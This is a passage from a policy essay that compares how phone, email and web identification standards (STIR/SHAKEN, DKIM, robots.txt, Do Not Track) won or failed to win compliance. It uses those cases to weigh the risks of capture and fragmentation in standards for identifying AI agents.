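| A large customer or platform | Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their email since February 2024 | Access to inboxes |

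The email rule is close to what agent identification would need. With DKIM, one of the methods it requires, the sender's domain publishes a key and its mail server signs each message, much as Web Bot Auth works for web requests. The IETF published DKIM in 2007, but bulk senders could do without it until two companies with billions of inboxes required it.

### STIR/SHAKEN: adding a signature to phone calls

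Caller ID dates from a time when a few phone companies ran the network and trusted each other's data. Internet calling later let almost anyone use software to put any number in the caller ID field. Fraudsters used this to "spoof" numbers, for example by displaying a bank's number when they phoned its customers. STIR/SHAKEN is the American industry's response, and the closest precedent for adding identification to an existing network.

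The IETF's STIR working group designed the signature and the token that carries it, both of which any country could use. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an American standards body and one of the seven organisations behind 3GPP, wrote SHAKEN with an industry group called the SIP Forum. SHAKEN specifies how phone companies use the IETF's tools, what a signature certifies and who may sign, so the IETF never had to decide which phone companies deserve trust.

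Suppose a pharmacy in Ohio phones a customer about a prescription:

1. The pharmacy's phone company checks which customer is calling and whether the number on display belongs to that customer.
2. It creates a token with both phone numbers, the time and a grade for its own confidence. It signs the token with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Other phone companies on the route pass the token along.
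4. The customer's phone company fetches the signer's certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and verifies the signature.
5. It uses the result, along with other data about the call, to decide whether to let the phone ring, add a warning such as "Scam Likely" or block the call.

The main part of the token might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "attest": "A",
  "orig": { "tn": "16145550143" },
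  "dest": { "tn": ["16145550178"] },
  "iat": 1796482800,
  "origid": "7f3c21d8-..."
}
```

The last field is a code that the signing company can use later to work out where the call entered its network. `attest` is the grade, or attestation level. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing tougher rules, sets out the three levels:

- A means that the company put the call onto the Internet-based phone network, knows its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
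- B means that it put the call on the network and knows the customer but has not verified the number. The pharmacy might get a B if it had rented its number from a different company.
- C means that it can't vouch for the caller, usually because the call came from somewhere else.

None of the levels indicates whether what the caller says is true, so a fraudster who calls from a number he has properly rented is entitled to level A.

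A phone company needs a certificate for the key it signs with. It first applies to a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, for a credential that shows it is an authorised provider. It then takes the credential to one of the approved certification authorities, of which there were 11 in April 2026, and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to keep showing the credential. An industry-run Governance Authority (STI-GA) under ATIS sets the policies and can have a credential revoked. Phone companies pay for this system through annual fees of between $450 and $97,500 (STI-GA, 2026).

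The industry set up the STIR/SHAKEN framework in 2018. In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which named STIR/SHAKEN and directed the FCC to require it in the Internet-based parts of phone networks. FCC commissioner Trusty (2026) quotes the Act's call for "the speedy implementation" of the technology. The FCC gave large providers until the end of June 2021 to comply and gave many smaller ones longer.

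A law that requires a standard can fall behind as the standard is updated. The FCC's rules require only the versions that were current when each provider first had to comply. For the earliest group, those are the versions from March 2020. In May 2026 the FCC was still asking whether to require the latest versions. ATIS had told the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations".

### Signed calls and illegal calls

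The mandate did get companies to sign. STI-GA counted more than 1,900 authorised providers in 2025, over 550 of which joined that year, after the FCC stopped phone companies from relying on someone else's certificate. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found signatures on 54.8% of calls reaching the software firm's customers. That was the highest share the firm had measured, five years after the first deadline.

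The levels give some indication of whether a call is a robocall (an automated call, usually with a recorded message). In the same data, robocalls made up 1.6% of the calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls.

The FCC's notice cites worse figures. Numeracle, a company that vets callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. These figures make the signatures look somewhat less reliable than they are, since an illegal call from the caller's own number can deserve an A, and a B never vouches for the number. But an A on a spoofed call is false. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom relied on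 its customer's general assurance about the numbers and gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

The ATIS standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and Numeracle points out that these companies earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity".

Robocall volume has barely changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the call-blocking app YouMail counted 52.5 billion robocalls in the United States in 2025, and between about 50 and 55 billion in each of the past five years. Volume may have fallen modestly since then. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives 48.7 billion for the 12 months to June 2026, which continued the lowest run since November 2022. These totals are a poor measure of fraud because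 they include legal robocalls, such as appointment reminders, but they suggest that signatures have not driven robocallers off the network.

### Older networks and foreign gateways

A token can travel only over networks that use the Internet's call-setup protocol. If any company on the route still uses older switching equipment, the token is lost and the call arrives unsigned. TNS (2025), which analyses calls for operators, found that 84% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from other companies.

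TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that certain signers deliberately use the gap, routing calls over old equipment "to launder their identity". The FCC has proposed making phone companies refuse unsigned calls that arrive over Internet connections, but a call that lost its token on older equipment looks much like one that never had a token.

When a call comes from abroad, the first American company to receive it, called a gateway provider, has to sign it but has no relationship with the caller, so it normally gives the call a C. If a fraudster overseas displays the Ohio pharmacy's number, the customer's phone company sees a C from a gateway. An American customer calling home on holiday could get the same C, so blocking every such call would be a mistake. Signatures from foreign phone companies would help, but only if the two countries trust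 each other's certificates. STI-GA has hired an outside agency to run background checks on foreign governance bodies that want to connect to the American system, and expected its first application in 2026.

Fraudsters appear to have moved inside the country. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of the suspicious calls that investigators traced in 2020 had a foreign origin, compared with fewer than 10% in 2025. These figures rely on phone companies' own statements about where they are based. One newer method is the SIM box, which holds many SIM cards and places calls through an ordinary mobile network, where they look like any other subscriber's calls.

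### Traceback

The same law supported tracing calls to their source after the fact. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, has been the FCC's designated body for this since 2020. As Bercu (2025), the group's director, explains, a trace starts with a suspicious call, often one that reached a decoy number or that the police reported. The group asks the phone company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the company whose customer made the call.

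Each company in a trace must answer within 24 hours. The average trace in 2024 had 4.9 steps (Industry Traceback Group, 2025), so it could take about five days if every company used its full time. A signature can shorten this by identifying the signer immediately. In 65% of traces in 2025, the company where the call originated had signed it.

The group completed or attempted 5,014 traces in 2024, including 1,408 of live scam calls. Of the suspected robocall traces it completed, 69% ended with the caller warned or cut off, down from 84% the year before. It identified 714 phone companies, of which 275 were new to it, and 77 had failed to answer at least three requests.

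Traceback has had its clearest success when regulators acted on its findings. Kevin Rupy, a lawyer who helped develop the traceback group, told Congress about a campaign that made more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021 (*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, 2026). The FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying the calls, and the number of calls fell by 80% within a day.

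Without such an order, identifying a phone company often changes little. One firm told the FCC that 45 carriers accounted for 90% of the problematic calls it analysed. Consumer advocates said that investigators had traced a company called SK Teleco many times while other phone companies kept accepting its calls. The Governance Authority revoked 99 companies' credentials in 2025 for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, but it told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked any on its own initiative for false attestations. It says the companies it challenged corrected the problem. The FCC now proposes to require the Authority to collect evidence from the traceback group and act on it, possibly within ten business days.

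### Two voluntary signals: robots.txt and Do Not Track

A robots.txt file is a request that a website makes to crawlers. As Calvano (2025) recounts in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, the practice began in 1994. A hotel that wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler off its whole site, and all crawlers away from its booking pages, could publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /book/
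```

RFC 9309, the IETF's standard for robots.txt, says that robots.txt rules are not a form of access control. A crawler that ignores them can still fetch the page unless the site blocks it by other means. Search engines have mostly complied, probably because they depend on websites' goodwill and websites want to appear in the results.

AI companies comply less, and their compliance fell through 2025. TollBit (2025), which monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge them, found that the share of AI bots' requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that TollBit's figure had reached 30% by the final quarter of 2025, and was 42% for ChatGPT-User, the software that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

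A later TollBit report, on the first half of 2026, used a slightly different measure. According to PPC Land (2026), about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that sites had told them to avoid. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. TollBit profits from concern about bots and can count only bots that identify themselves, so its numbers might be too high or too low.

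Part of the conflict is over what the file covers. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey it, on the grounds that a person has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its page fetcher, and Google states in its documentation that fetchers of this kind generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it. The question matters a great deal for agents, because the hotel's file above puts the booking page off limits to the traveller's agent if the agent is a crawler, but doesn't apply if the agent is more like her browser.

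Do Not Track had even less effect. From 2011, browsers offered a setting that added the line `DNT: 1` to each request, asking websites not to track the user. The World Wide Web Consortium tried for years to write a standard for it, but advertisers and privacy groups could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Microsoft then turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertisers objected that a default did not express the user's choice. The working group closed in January 2019 with the standard unfinished. Users also had no practical way to tell whether a site had respected their request.

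Its successor, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way, with the browser adding `Sec-GPC: 1` to each request. The difference is that California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as an opt-out from the sale of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring the signal.

### The AI Preferences group

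The IETF is trying to give websites a more precise signal than robots.txt. In 2025 it chartered its AI Preferences group to write a vocabulary for preferences, such as allowing search indexing but refusing AI training, and a way to attach them to content. CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* observes that compliance would remain voluntary unless a law required it. In its summary of a 2026 meeting, the IETF group likewise states that it is not creating any means of enforcement.

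The work has gone slowly. After the July 2025 meeting, Common Crawl, which runs a large public crawler, called the group's session productive and "quite encouraging" in its *IETF 123 Report* (2025). A final call for objections then failed to produce consensus, and the chairs cut the plan back to a minimal version. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, said in March that the group had removed many contentious terms but made little progress between meetings, according to IETF minutes (2026).

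Both documents were due in August 2026. The draft on attaching preferences had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. The August version of the vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), opens with a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus.

European law could give opt-out standards some force. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* explains that the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires publishers who opt out of data mining to do so in machine-readable form, which creates a need for an agreed format. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, already commits developers to follow robots.txt when they crawl for training data. Neither the directive nor the code was written for the case where an agent opens one page because its user asked.

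### What separates the cases

| Standard | Who has to act | What they risk by ignoring it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | Phone companies | Fines, and other companies' refusal to carry their calls | The next company on the route |
| Email authentication | Bulk senders | Access to large email services | The receiving mail server |
| Global Privacy Control | Businesses with websites | Fines in California and some other states | A regulator that tests the site |
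| robots.txt | Crawlers | Usually nothing, unless the site also blocks them | The website, if the crawler gives its name |
| Do Not Track | Websites | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone |

Companies obey an identification standard when someone can see violations and punish them without losing much business. Technical quality explains very little of the difference in compliance. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control each consist of one short line, and they differ mainly in that a company can be fined for ignoring Global Privacy Control. A phone company that refuses calls from an unlisted company loses only a little traffic, and the law requires it to refuse them, whereas a hotel that blocks every website visitor who might be a bot violating the standard loses guests.

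Compliance also depends on agreement about what a standard's terms mean. Do Not Track failed partly because of disagreement over what "tracking" meant, and robots.txt is weakening because of disagreement over whether a page fetcher counts as a crawler. An agent identifier would face the same problem, since neither the IETF nor 3GPP has settled what counts as an agent in the settings where the identifier would apply.

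Web Bot Auth could follow email's path for agents in data centres, with large websites, or the companies that protect them, in Gmail's role. Cloudflare has already moved in this direction. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has blocked agents by default on pages with advertising on sites that newly join its network. The comparison does not hold for agents that work through a person's own browser. Gmail can insist on signatures from bulk senders because it sees how much mail each one sends, but a hotel cannot tell from a single request how many the sender makes.

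Phone regulators also control access to phone numbers and networks, which callers need. The FCC decides who may obtain numbers. Since it tightened its rules in December 2025 (FCC, 2025), Internet phone companies that get numbers directly have had to certify that they comply with its robocall rules. The FCC also keeps a database of phone companies, which had 10,872 filings in April 2026, and other phone companies are barred from accepting calls from a company that isn't in it. An agent provider, by contrast, needs only a domain name, which costs a few dollars and isn't issued by a regulator. A duty written into mobile operators' licences would still miss the agents that never register.

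Even a binding rule would more reliably get agent providers to sign their requests than to sign them truthfully. Suppose providers had to grade their requests the way phone companies grade calls, with an A when the provider knows the user and has confirmed that she approved the booking. Hotels would favour requests with an A, so providers that want their agents' requests accepted would be tempted to give every request an A. To avoid repeating STIR/SHAKEN's experience, whoever issues the credentials would need evidence of false grades from the start and be willing to cut off paying members.

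### Laws on agent identification in 2026

American and European law still doesn't require AI agents to identify themselves to networks or websites, and as of early December 2026 no prominent bill appears to propose such a duty. The existing duties concern dealings with people. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An agent that fills in a hotel's booking form may never deal with a person at the hotel, so these laws may not require it to identify itself to the hotel.

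Phone calls are the closest to having a rule of this kind. The QUIET Act, a bill in Congress, would require robocallers who use AI to imitate a human to say so at the start of the call. Rupy opposed it in his July testimony, arguing that honest businesses would bear the burden and fraudsters would ignore it. An American agent that phones a restaurant is already partly identified in the network, because its phone company has to sign the call like any other. The restaurant's phone company can learn which company signed and how far it vouches for the number, but the signed token has no field for whether the speaker is a person or software.

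## The objection from capture

If an identification standard can become binding, it matters a great deal who writes it. A few companies or governments that controlled an agent standard could use it to favour their own products, watch people or shut out rivals, and those they harmed would find the standard hard to ignore.

### Dominance and capture

A group captures a standards process when it controls the process and turns the results to its own advantage. Sending the most engineers or submitting the most proposals does not by itself amount to capture, since companies come to standards meetings to pursue their interests, as everyone there knows. According to Baron and Kanevskaia in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, rivals may fight hard for their proposals, but a chair or an organisation that takes sides violates the norms of the field.

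One of the court cases they cite shows how few people it can take to capture a standards body. In the 1970s, an executive at a company that made safety devices for boilers was also vice-chair of a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chair helped produce an official letter that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's device, and his company's sales staff showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

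Submitting many contributions can also have little influence on a standard. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) cites a study of 3GPP in which contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to be accepted than those from established companies.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that standards bodies are open to capture goes roughly like this:

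1. Taking part is costly.
2. Those who pay the cost have an interest in the result.
3. Technical choices can serve that interest.
4. Outsiders notice too late to change the result.

The first premise is well supported. A company pays about 32,000 Swiss francs a year for full membership of the ITU-T, but the larger expense is its experts' time. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) report in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that writing a standard can take from eighteen months to more than three years, and that whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized influence on the final text. According to PYMNTS (2024), only a very small group of 3GPP participants contributes the technologies behind cellular standards. A consultancy's study ranked Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia as the top contributors to 5G, according to EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in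 5G contributions* (2020).

On the second premise, the employers behind six of the main agent drafts of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who is paying. One of the six is *AI Agent protocols for 6G systems* (Stephan, Schott and colleagues, 2025), and the other five appear in earlier sections.

| Subject of the draft | Authors' employers |
|---|---|
| A framework for agent communication | China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud |
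| Agent protocols for 6G | Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, China Mobile, Huawei |
| Collaboration between agents in 6G | ZTE, China Telecom |
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | Cloudflare, Google |
| Agent identity and permissions (AIMS) | Amazon, OpenAI, Okta and other companies |
| Audit records | Ericsson, Fraunhofer SIT |

The six drafts have authors from at least 15 employers, including five operators and three network equipment makers. Fraunhofer SIT, a research institute, is the only employer that isn't a company. No author works for a consumer group or a civil-liberties organisation. Six drafts are a small sample of the many posted. IETF participants formally speak for themselves, but their employers usually pay for their time.

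The third premise holds whenever a standard forces some companies to change their products more than others. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?*, explains that a company wants a standard to match what it already makes, because this lowers its own costs and raises its competitors'. The company may also collect royalties if the standard requires technology it has patented.

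Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the standards body. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study for NIST, criticizes the ITU-T for showing its working documents only to members and removing the editors' names from finished texts. 3GPP publishes its meeting papers, but an outsider has to know which of several thousand matter. Even governments can miss what is happening. Pollock and Taylor (2022), in *Understanding China’s Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, write that China's skilful use of procedure initially caught democratic countries "napping".

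The premise is much weaker for the IETF, where critics of Web Bot Auth challenged its purpose at the group's first meeting.

### Equipment vendors and operators

Baron and Kanevskaia counted who attends and chairs meetings in 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE group that standardises Wi-Fi. People from Western countries were still a large majority of attendees in all three. By the end of the period they studied, Huawei had become the first company to send the most people to all three. Huawei's staff also chaired more than their share of meetings, but so did the staff of other large companies. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm held many posts in 3GPP, as Cisco did in the IETF. The best predictor of becoming a chair was experience in the organisation, which favours companies that can afford to send the same people for years.

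The dispute over 5G channel coding shows how these companies use their influence. Radio interference corrupts some of the bits a phone sends. The phone therefore uses a "channel code" to compute extra bits from the message, which let the receiver correct the errors. Every 5G phone and base station has to use the same codes. In 2016, Qualcomm and many other companies favoured a code called LDPC, while Huawei backed a newer one, the polar code.

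The arguments were technical, and the companies making them had money at stake. In 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a paper for the October meeting in Lisbon, Ericsson, Orange, Sony and others warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which had no commercial implementations. They also raised concerns about LDPC.

China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises what happened next, as told by Huang Ying, a vice-president of the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. The Lisbon meeting accepted LDPC for large blocks of data. Lenovo and many other Chinese and foreign companies had supported this choice. Huawei and Lenovo then discussed their differences, and in Nevada the following month Lenovo supported polar codes. The companies settled on a compromise in which 5G uses LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control messages. Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global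 Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) reported the Nevada decision as a major advance for Beijing.

When Chinese web users later learned that Lenovo had once voted against Huawei's proposal, many accused it of disloyalty. Lenovo's leaders explained publicly that it had voted for Huawei in a later round because "Chinese companies should unite", according to Los Angeles Times' *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China* (2020). This opinion piece concludes that on 5G standards Lenovo answers more to Huawei and Chinese nationalists than to its shareholders. That is too strong, since Lenovo had voted against Huawei, and its leaders were trying to calm an angry public. But the episode suggests that a Chinese company may now find it harder to vote against a national champion.

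Neither side captured 3GPP in this dispute. A proposal needed 71% of the vote, so neither Qualcomm's supporters nor Huawei's could impose their choice. Using two codes also has a technical justification, because they suit messages of different lengths. Still, the compromise put both camps' codes in every 5G phone, and phone makers have to support both. It has also lasted, since 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) takes the same two codes as the baseline for 6G. A decision in 2027 or 2028 about who issues agents' identifiers could be equally hard to reverse.

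In 2011 TruePosition, an American company with a method for locating mobile phones, sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, alleging that they had abused their positions as chairs in 3GPP to keep its method out of the 4G standard. The case ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

Most 3GPP contributors favour registering agents inside the operator's core network, which is a warning sign of capture. Equipment makers sell core networks and operators run them, so both would benefit. They may also be right on the merits, since the SIM check happens in the core network. Apple and Samsung, which have other interests, also helped to edit the summary of the proposals. Vendors and operators clearly dominate this work, but there is no public evidence that they have misused the rules to exclude an alternative.

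### States

Most of the concern about states has focused on China and the ITU-T. Klotz collected 49,076 contributions made to ITU-T study groups between 2000 and September 2022. Chinese organisations submitted 35% of them, compared with 12% from South Korea and 9% from the United States. China's share of the annual total rose from about 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021. Five companies (Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom) submitted almost a quarter of the contributions over the whole period.

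China's share of leadership posts depends on how much competition there is for them. The ITU-T's study groups divide their work into units called "Questions". Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor, found that 56 of the 81 Questions had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur organising the drafting between 2017 and 2021. But China held only one of the 11 study-group chairs in the following period. Exovera concludes that China uses posts and procedures that are open to almost anyone who wants them.

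A high count of proposals can also exaggerate influence. The Chinese government has paid companies for each proposal they submit to an international body. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, this has produced many weak proposals that groups quickly reject. Some American companies have left the ITU-T partly because of these proposals, which increases China's share further.

There have been attempts at manipulation. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. To find out how common this is, they read 2021 submissions to NIST from 15 American organisations, mostly industry associations. One described a case of undue Chinese influence and two more said that the problem existed. They concluded from these submissions and from conversations with standards professionals that manipulation is rare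 and mostly unsuccessful. The conclusion is tentative, because some organisations may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China. Nanni (2021) reached a compatible view in *The `China' question in mobile Internet standard-making* after interviewing experts on 3GPP. He argues that Chinese participants have gained influence within the existing system without necessarily trying to change its rules.

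None of these studies covers the ITU-T's work on agents, most of which began in 2026. They also look mainly for one country gaining at another's expense, but states that are otherwise rivals may want the same thing from a network, at their citizens' expense. Becker, ten Oever and Nanni (2024), in *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition*, found that the contest over 5G between China and the West is not reflected in 3GPP's standards for lawful interception. PITG (2025), a group of public-interest technologists, warns that without strong protections for the public, standards bodies risk putting state surveillance ahead of collective security.

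Police forces everywhere might also want a register that links agents to subscribers. If a legislature openly required the register and a standards body designed it, the body would be carrying out public policy, however unwise. It would be capture if agencies quietly added access for themselves to a register that 3GPP had approved for discovering agents. So far this is only a fear, because 3GPP has not decided how the register would work and no agency is known to have asked for access.

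### Web platforms

A website with many customers could use a fairly written standard to decide which agents may compete with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made this point central to its case against two IETF groups in June 2026. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues that some companies are trying to build their business models into Internet standards.

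She mainly objects to Web Bot Auth, though she welcomes the part of its work that would protect sites from overload. She argues that once a site can reliably identify bots, its operator can more easily block anyone, including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admit only bots on an approved list, they can charge for a place on it, which large AI companies could afford but many researchers, archivists and startups could not. She objects to the AI Preferences group for a similar reason. Publishers could use the group's signals to refuse crawling for AI training or search, and some countries might make these signals legally binding. EFF concludes that the proposals would effectively give website operators a veto over journalism, archiving and tools for people with disabilities.

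The Web Bot Auth group had heard much the same warning at its first meeting. McKenna (2025), in *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, predicted that sites would block their "opponents". Her examples included Walmart and Amazon, governments and watchdogs, and the social network X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies hate speech online. Sarah McKenna runs Sequentum, which sells tools for collecting web data, so she has a commercial reason to oppose blocking, but her examples still deserve attention. X sued the Center in 2023 after the Center collected posts for its research, and a federal judge dismissed the case the following year.

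Shopping agents have already caused a similar conflict. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon has a reason to want agents identified, since it is responsible for its customers' accounts. But it also offers its own shopping assistant, and would gain if customers could not use anyone else's.

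McKenna proposes instead to accredit AI companies for how they obtain and use data, much as auditors certify a company's security. That would move the decision from the website to whoever runs the accreditation scheme, and a small archive might find an audit harder to afford than a signature.

Supporters of signing reply that sites already block bots by cruder means. A hotel that wants to stop scrapers can refuse every request from a cloud company's addresses, which also shuts out a university's research crawler on the same cloud. If the crawler signs its requests, the hotel can make an exception for it. The university needs only a domain and a key, and doesn't have to be well known or sign a contract with every site. Refusing to standardise signatures would leave the existing blocks in place and make mistaken ones harder to correct.

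This reply is good but incomplete. A signature lets the hotel recognise the university's crawler, but doesn't give the hotel a reason to trust it. The operator of a large site may never hear of a small crawler, or may not bother to review it. Signatures also make it easy to exclude a price-comparison service by name, as well as to admit a harmless bot.

Honest small bots have little to lose while signing stays optional in practice, but EFF's prediction becomes plausible if sites start refusing unsigned agents. Cloudflare's default block on agents is a step in that direction, although site owners can change the setting.

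Cloudflare has a strong interest in the outcome, because it proposed the signing scheme, keeps a list of verified bots, protects many of the sites that bots visit and has tested a system to charge crawlers. But the IETF has not simply done what Cloudflare wanted. The working group reopened the question of what signing was for and gave time to an anonymous alternative. EFF itself says that it and its allies have successfully resisted some of the most dangerous proposals. The danger from web platforms therefore lies mostly in how they would use a finished standard, which the IETF has little control over.

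### Open participation and civil society

Standards bodies usually mention openness first as a defence against capture, and it works best for people who already know how to use it. Daniel Gillmor, who has long worked as a technologist for the American Civil Liberties Union, changed the discussion of Web Bot Auth with his example of an anonymous price check. He could object from the floor without any membership, and engineers took the example seriously because it identified a specific failure.

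Few civil-society groups can employ someone like him. In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at the IETF, argues that its informal procedures and abrasive style of debate favour insiders, so that many people who are formally welcome feel excluded or leave. In 2017 she and Niels ten Oever published RFC 8280, which includes a list of questions to help engineers consider how a protocol might affect human rights. The RFC came from a research group, though, and no IETF rule obliges anyone to answer the questions.

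In other bodies, even a well-organised group may lose. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium approved a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. EFF, then a member, wanted companies to promise not to sue security researchers who examined the protection. It forced a vote of the members, who approved the standard by 108 to 57, with 20 abstaining. EFF then resigned. It had taken part early, understood the technology and used the available appeal, but large browser makers and film companies wanted the standard, and most voting members sided with them.

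3GPP is harder still for such groups to influence. They would have to join one of its seven partner organisations and then follow several working groups for years. Privacy groups are more likely to object after publication, as the Center for Democracy and Technology did with the American interception standard, and by then manufacturers may already be building the equipment.

### The duty to put end users first

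The Internet Architecture Board adopted a principle in 2020 that should help in these disputes. In RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, Mark Nottingham argues that the IETF should favour end users, the people whose activities a protocol ultimately supports, when their interests conflict with other parties'. When an agent books a trip, the end user would be the traveller, not her agent or the company that runs it.

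The principle rules out some arguments, such as defending an agent identifier simply because it would sell more subscriptions. But it doesn't settle the dispute over signing, because there are end users on both sides. The traveller wants her agent to get through, while other guests want the hotel site to keep working under automated traffic. For such conflicts, Nottingham advises minimising harm and designing for the worst environment in which people will use the protocol. This supports leaving signatures optional and keeping users' names out of them, but it is only advice, and working groups decide how to apply it.

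Nottingham returned to concentrated power in RFC 9518 (2023), which is about centralisation. He defines centralisation roughly as a situation where one company or a small group can observe, control or profit exclusively from an Internet function. He published it independently, so it does not represent the IETF's consensus. He doubts that standards alone can prevent centralisation, because the causes are often economic. He still recommends making it easy for users to switch providers and limiting the power that a protocol gives to intermediaries.

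Web Bot Auth does fairly well on the first recommendation. Each provider publishes its keys on its own domain, so no central registry can refuse to list it. But the design doesn't stop most sites from relying on two or three security companies to tell them which domains are trustworthy, and those companies could then exclude an agent from much of the web. The IETF could make it easier for sites to switch security companies, for example by standardising how sites export their rules, but it can't make thousands of small hotels assess bots for themselves.

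### Appeals and the freedom not to implement

An appeal can correct a biased chair more easily than a biased membership. Baron and Kanevskaia describe several appeals in which IETF participants accused chairs of favouring their employers' solutions. In at least two, the IETF's appeal bodies found no evidence of a conflict of interest. The chairs may have been fair, or bias may be hard to prove. In 3GPP, 30% of a working group can request a secret vote to dismiss a chair, but dismissal requires 71% of the votes. Neither appeals nor dismissal votes help people who never attended the meeting.

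Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the freedom not to implement a standard the most important protection. If a faction pushes through a bad standard, the rest of the industry can usually ignore it, as many companies have done with ITU-T Recommendations. Browser makers also ignored ETSI's weakened variant of TLS.

This freedom mostly belongs to companies large enough to do without the standard. Google can leave some of its agent's requests unsigned because few sites would risk blocking Google. If a site demands a signature from a student's research crawler, the student has to comply or give up on the site. The traveller can't remove an agent register from her operator's core network, and other operators available to her may run the same 3GPP system. The freedom can also disappear after a standard is published. Baron and Kanevskaia note that some African and Asian governments adopt ITU standards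 as regulation, so an operator there could lose the right to refuse a Recommendation it had little part in writing.

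## The objection from fragmentation

Fragmentation occurs when an interoperable network or standard splits into parts that do not work together. A government or company that can refuse one agent standard can also write another. Agent standards could cause fragmentation by accident if several bodies write rival versions, or states could cause it deliberately by rejecting a network that contains someone else's controls.

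### One booking, two identity schemes

Suppose the traveller lives in a country where mobile operators issue identifiers to agents, while hotels in Lisbon expect agents to sign their requests with Web Bot Auth. Her agent could run into three kinds of trouble.

First, the protocols don't interoperate. Her agent offers the identifier `agent27@operator.example` with a proof that only operators can check, but the hotel's server looks for a signature and a public key. Engineers can fix this by giving the agent both credentials, or by building a gateway that checks one and issues the other. But whoever ran the gateway would see every booking that went through it.

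National rules can conflict even when the protocols match. Suppose the user's country and Portugal both use signatures, but the user's country requires every signature to name a verified person, while Portugal forbids hotels to collect that name from someone who is only comparing prices. The hotel could read the agent's request, but the agent couldn't obey both laws with the same request. A gateway wouldn't help, so the two governments would have to agree on an exception.

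Finally, two standards bodies can work on the same subject and define it differently. The ITU's security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, defines an AI agent as autonomous software whose behaviour comes from model-based reasoning. 3GPP's draft definition is broader and requires neither a model nor autonomy. If the traveller's "agent" is a program that follows fixed rules to rebook her room when a flight is late, her operator could register it as an agent, and a hotel system built on Study Group 17's definition could reject it. This overlap doesn't break anything while both texts are drafts, but it takes up experts' time and makes companies wait, and it becomes a protocol problem if both come into use.

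### New IP

The best-known recent attempt to move Internet design to the ITU began in September 2019, when Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU-T's advisory group to start planning "New IP", a successor to the Internet Protocol, which carries nearly all data today.

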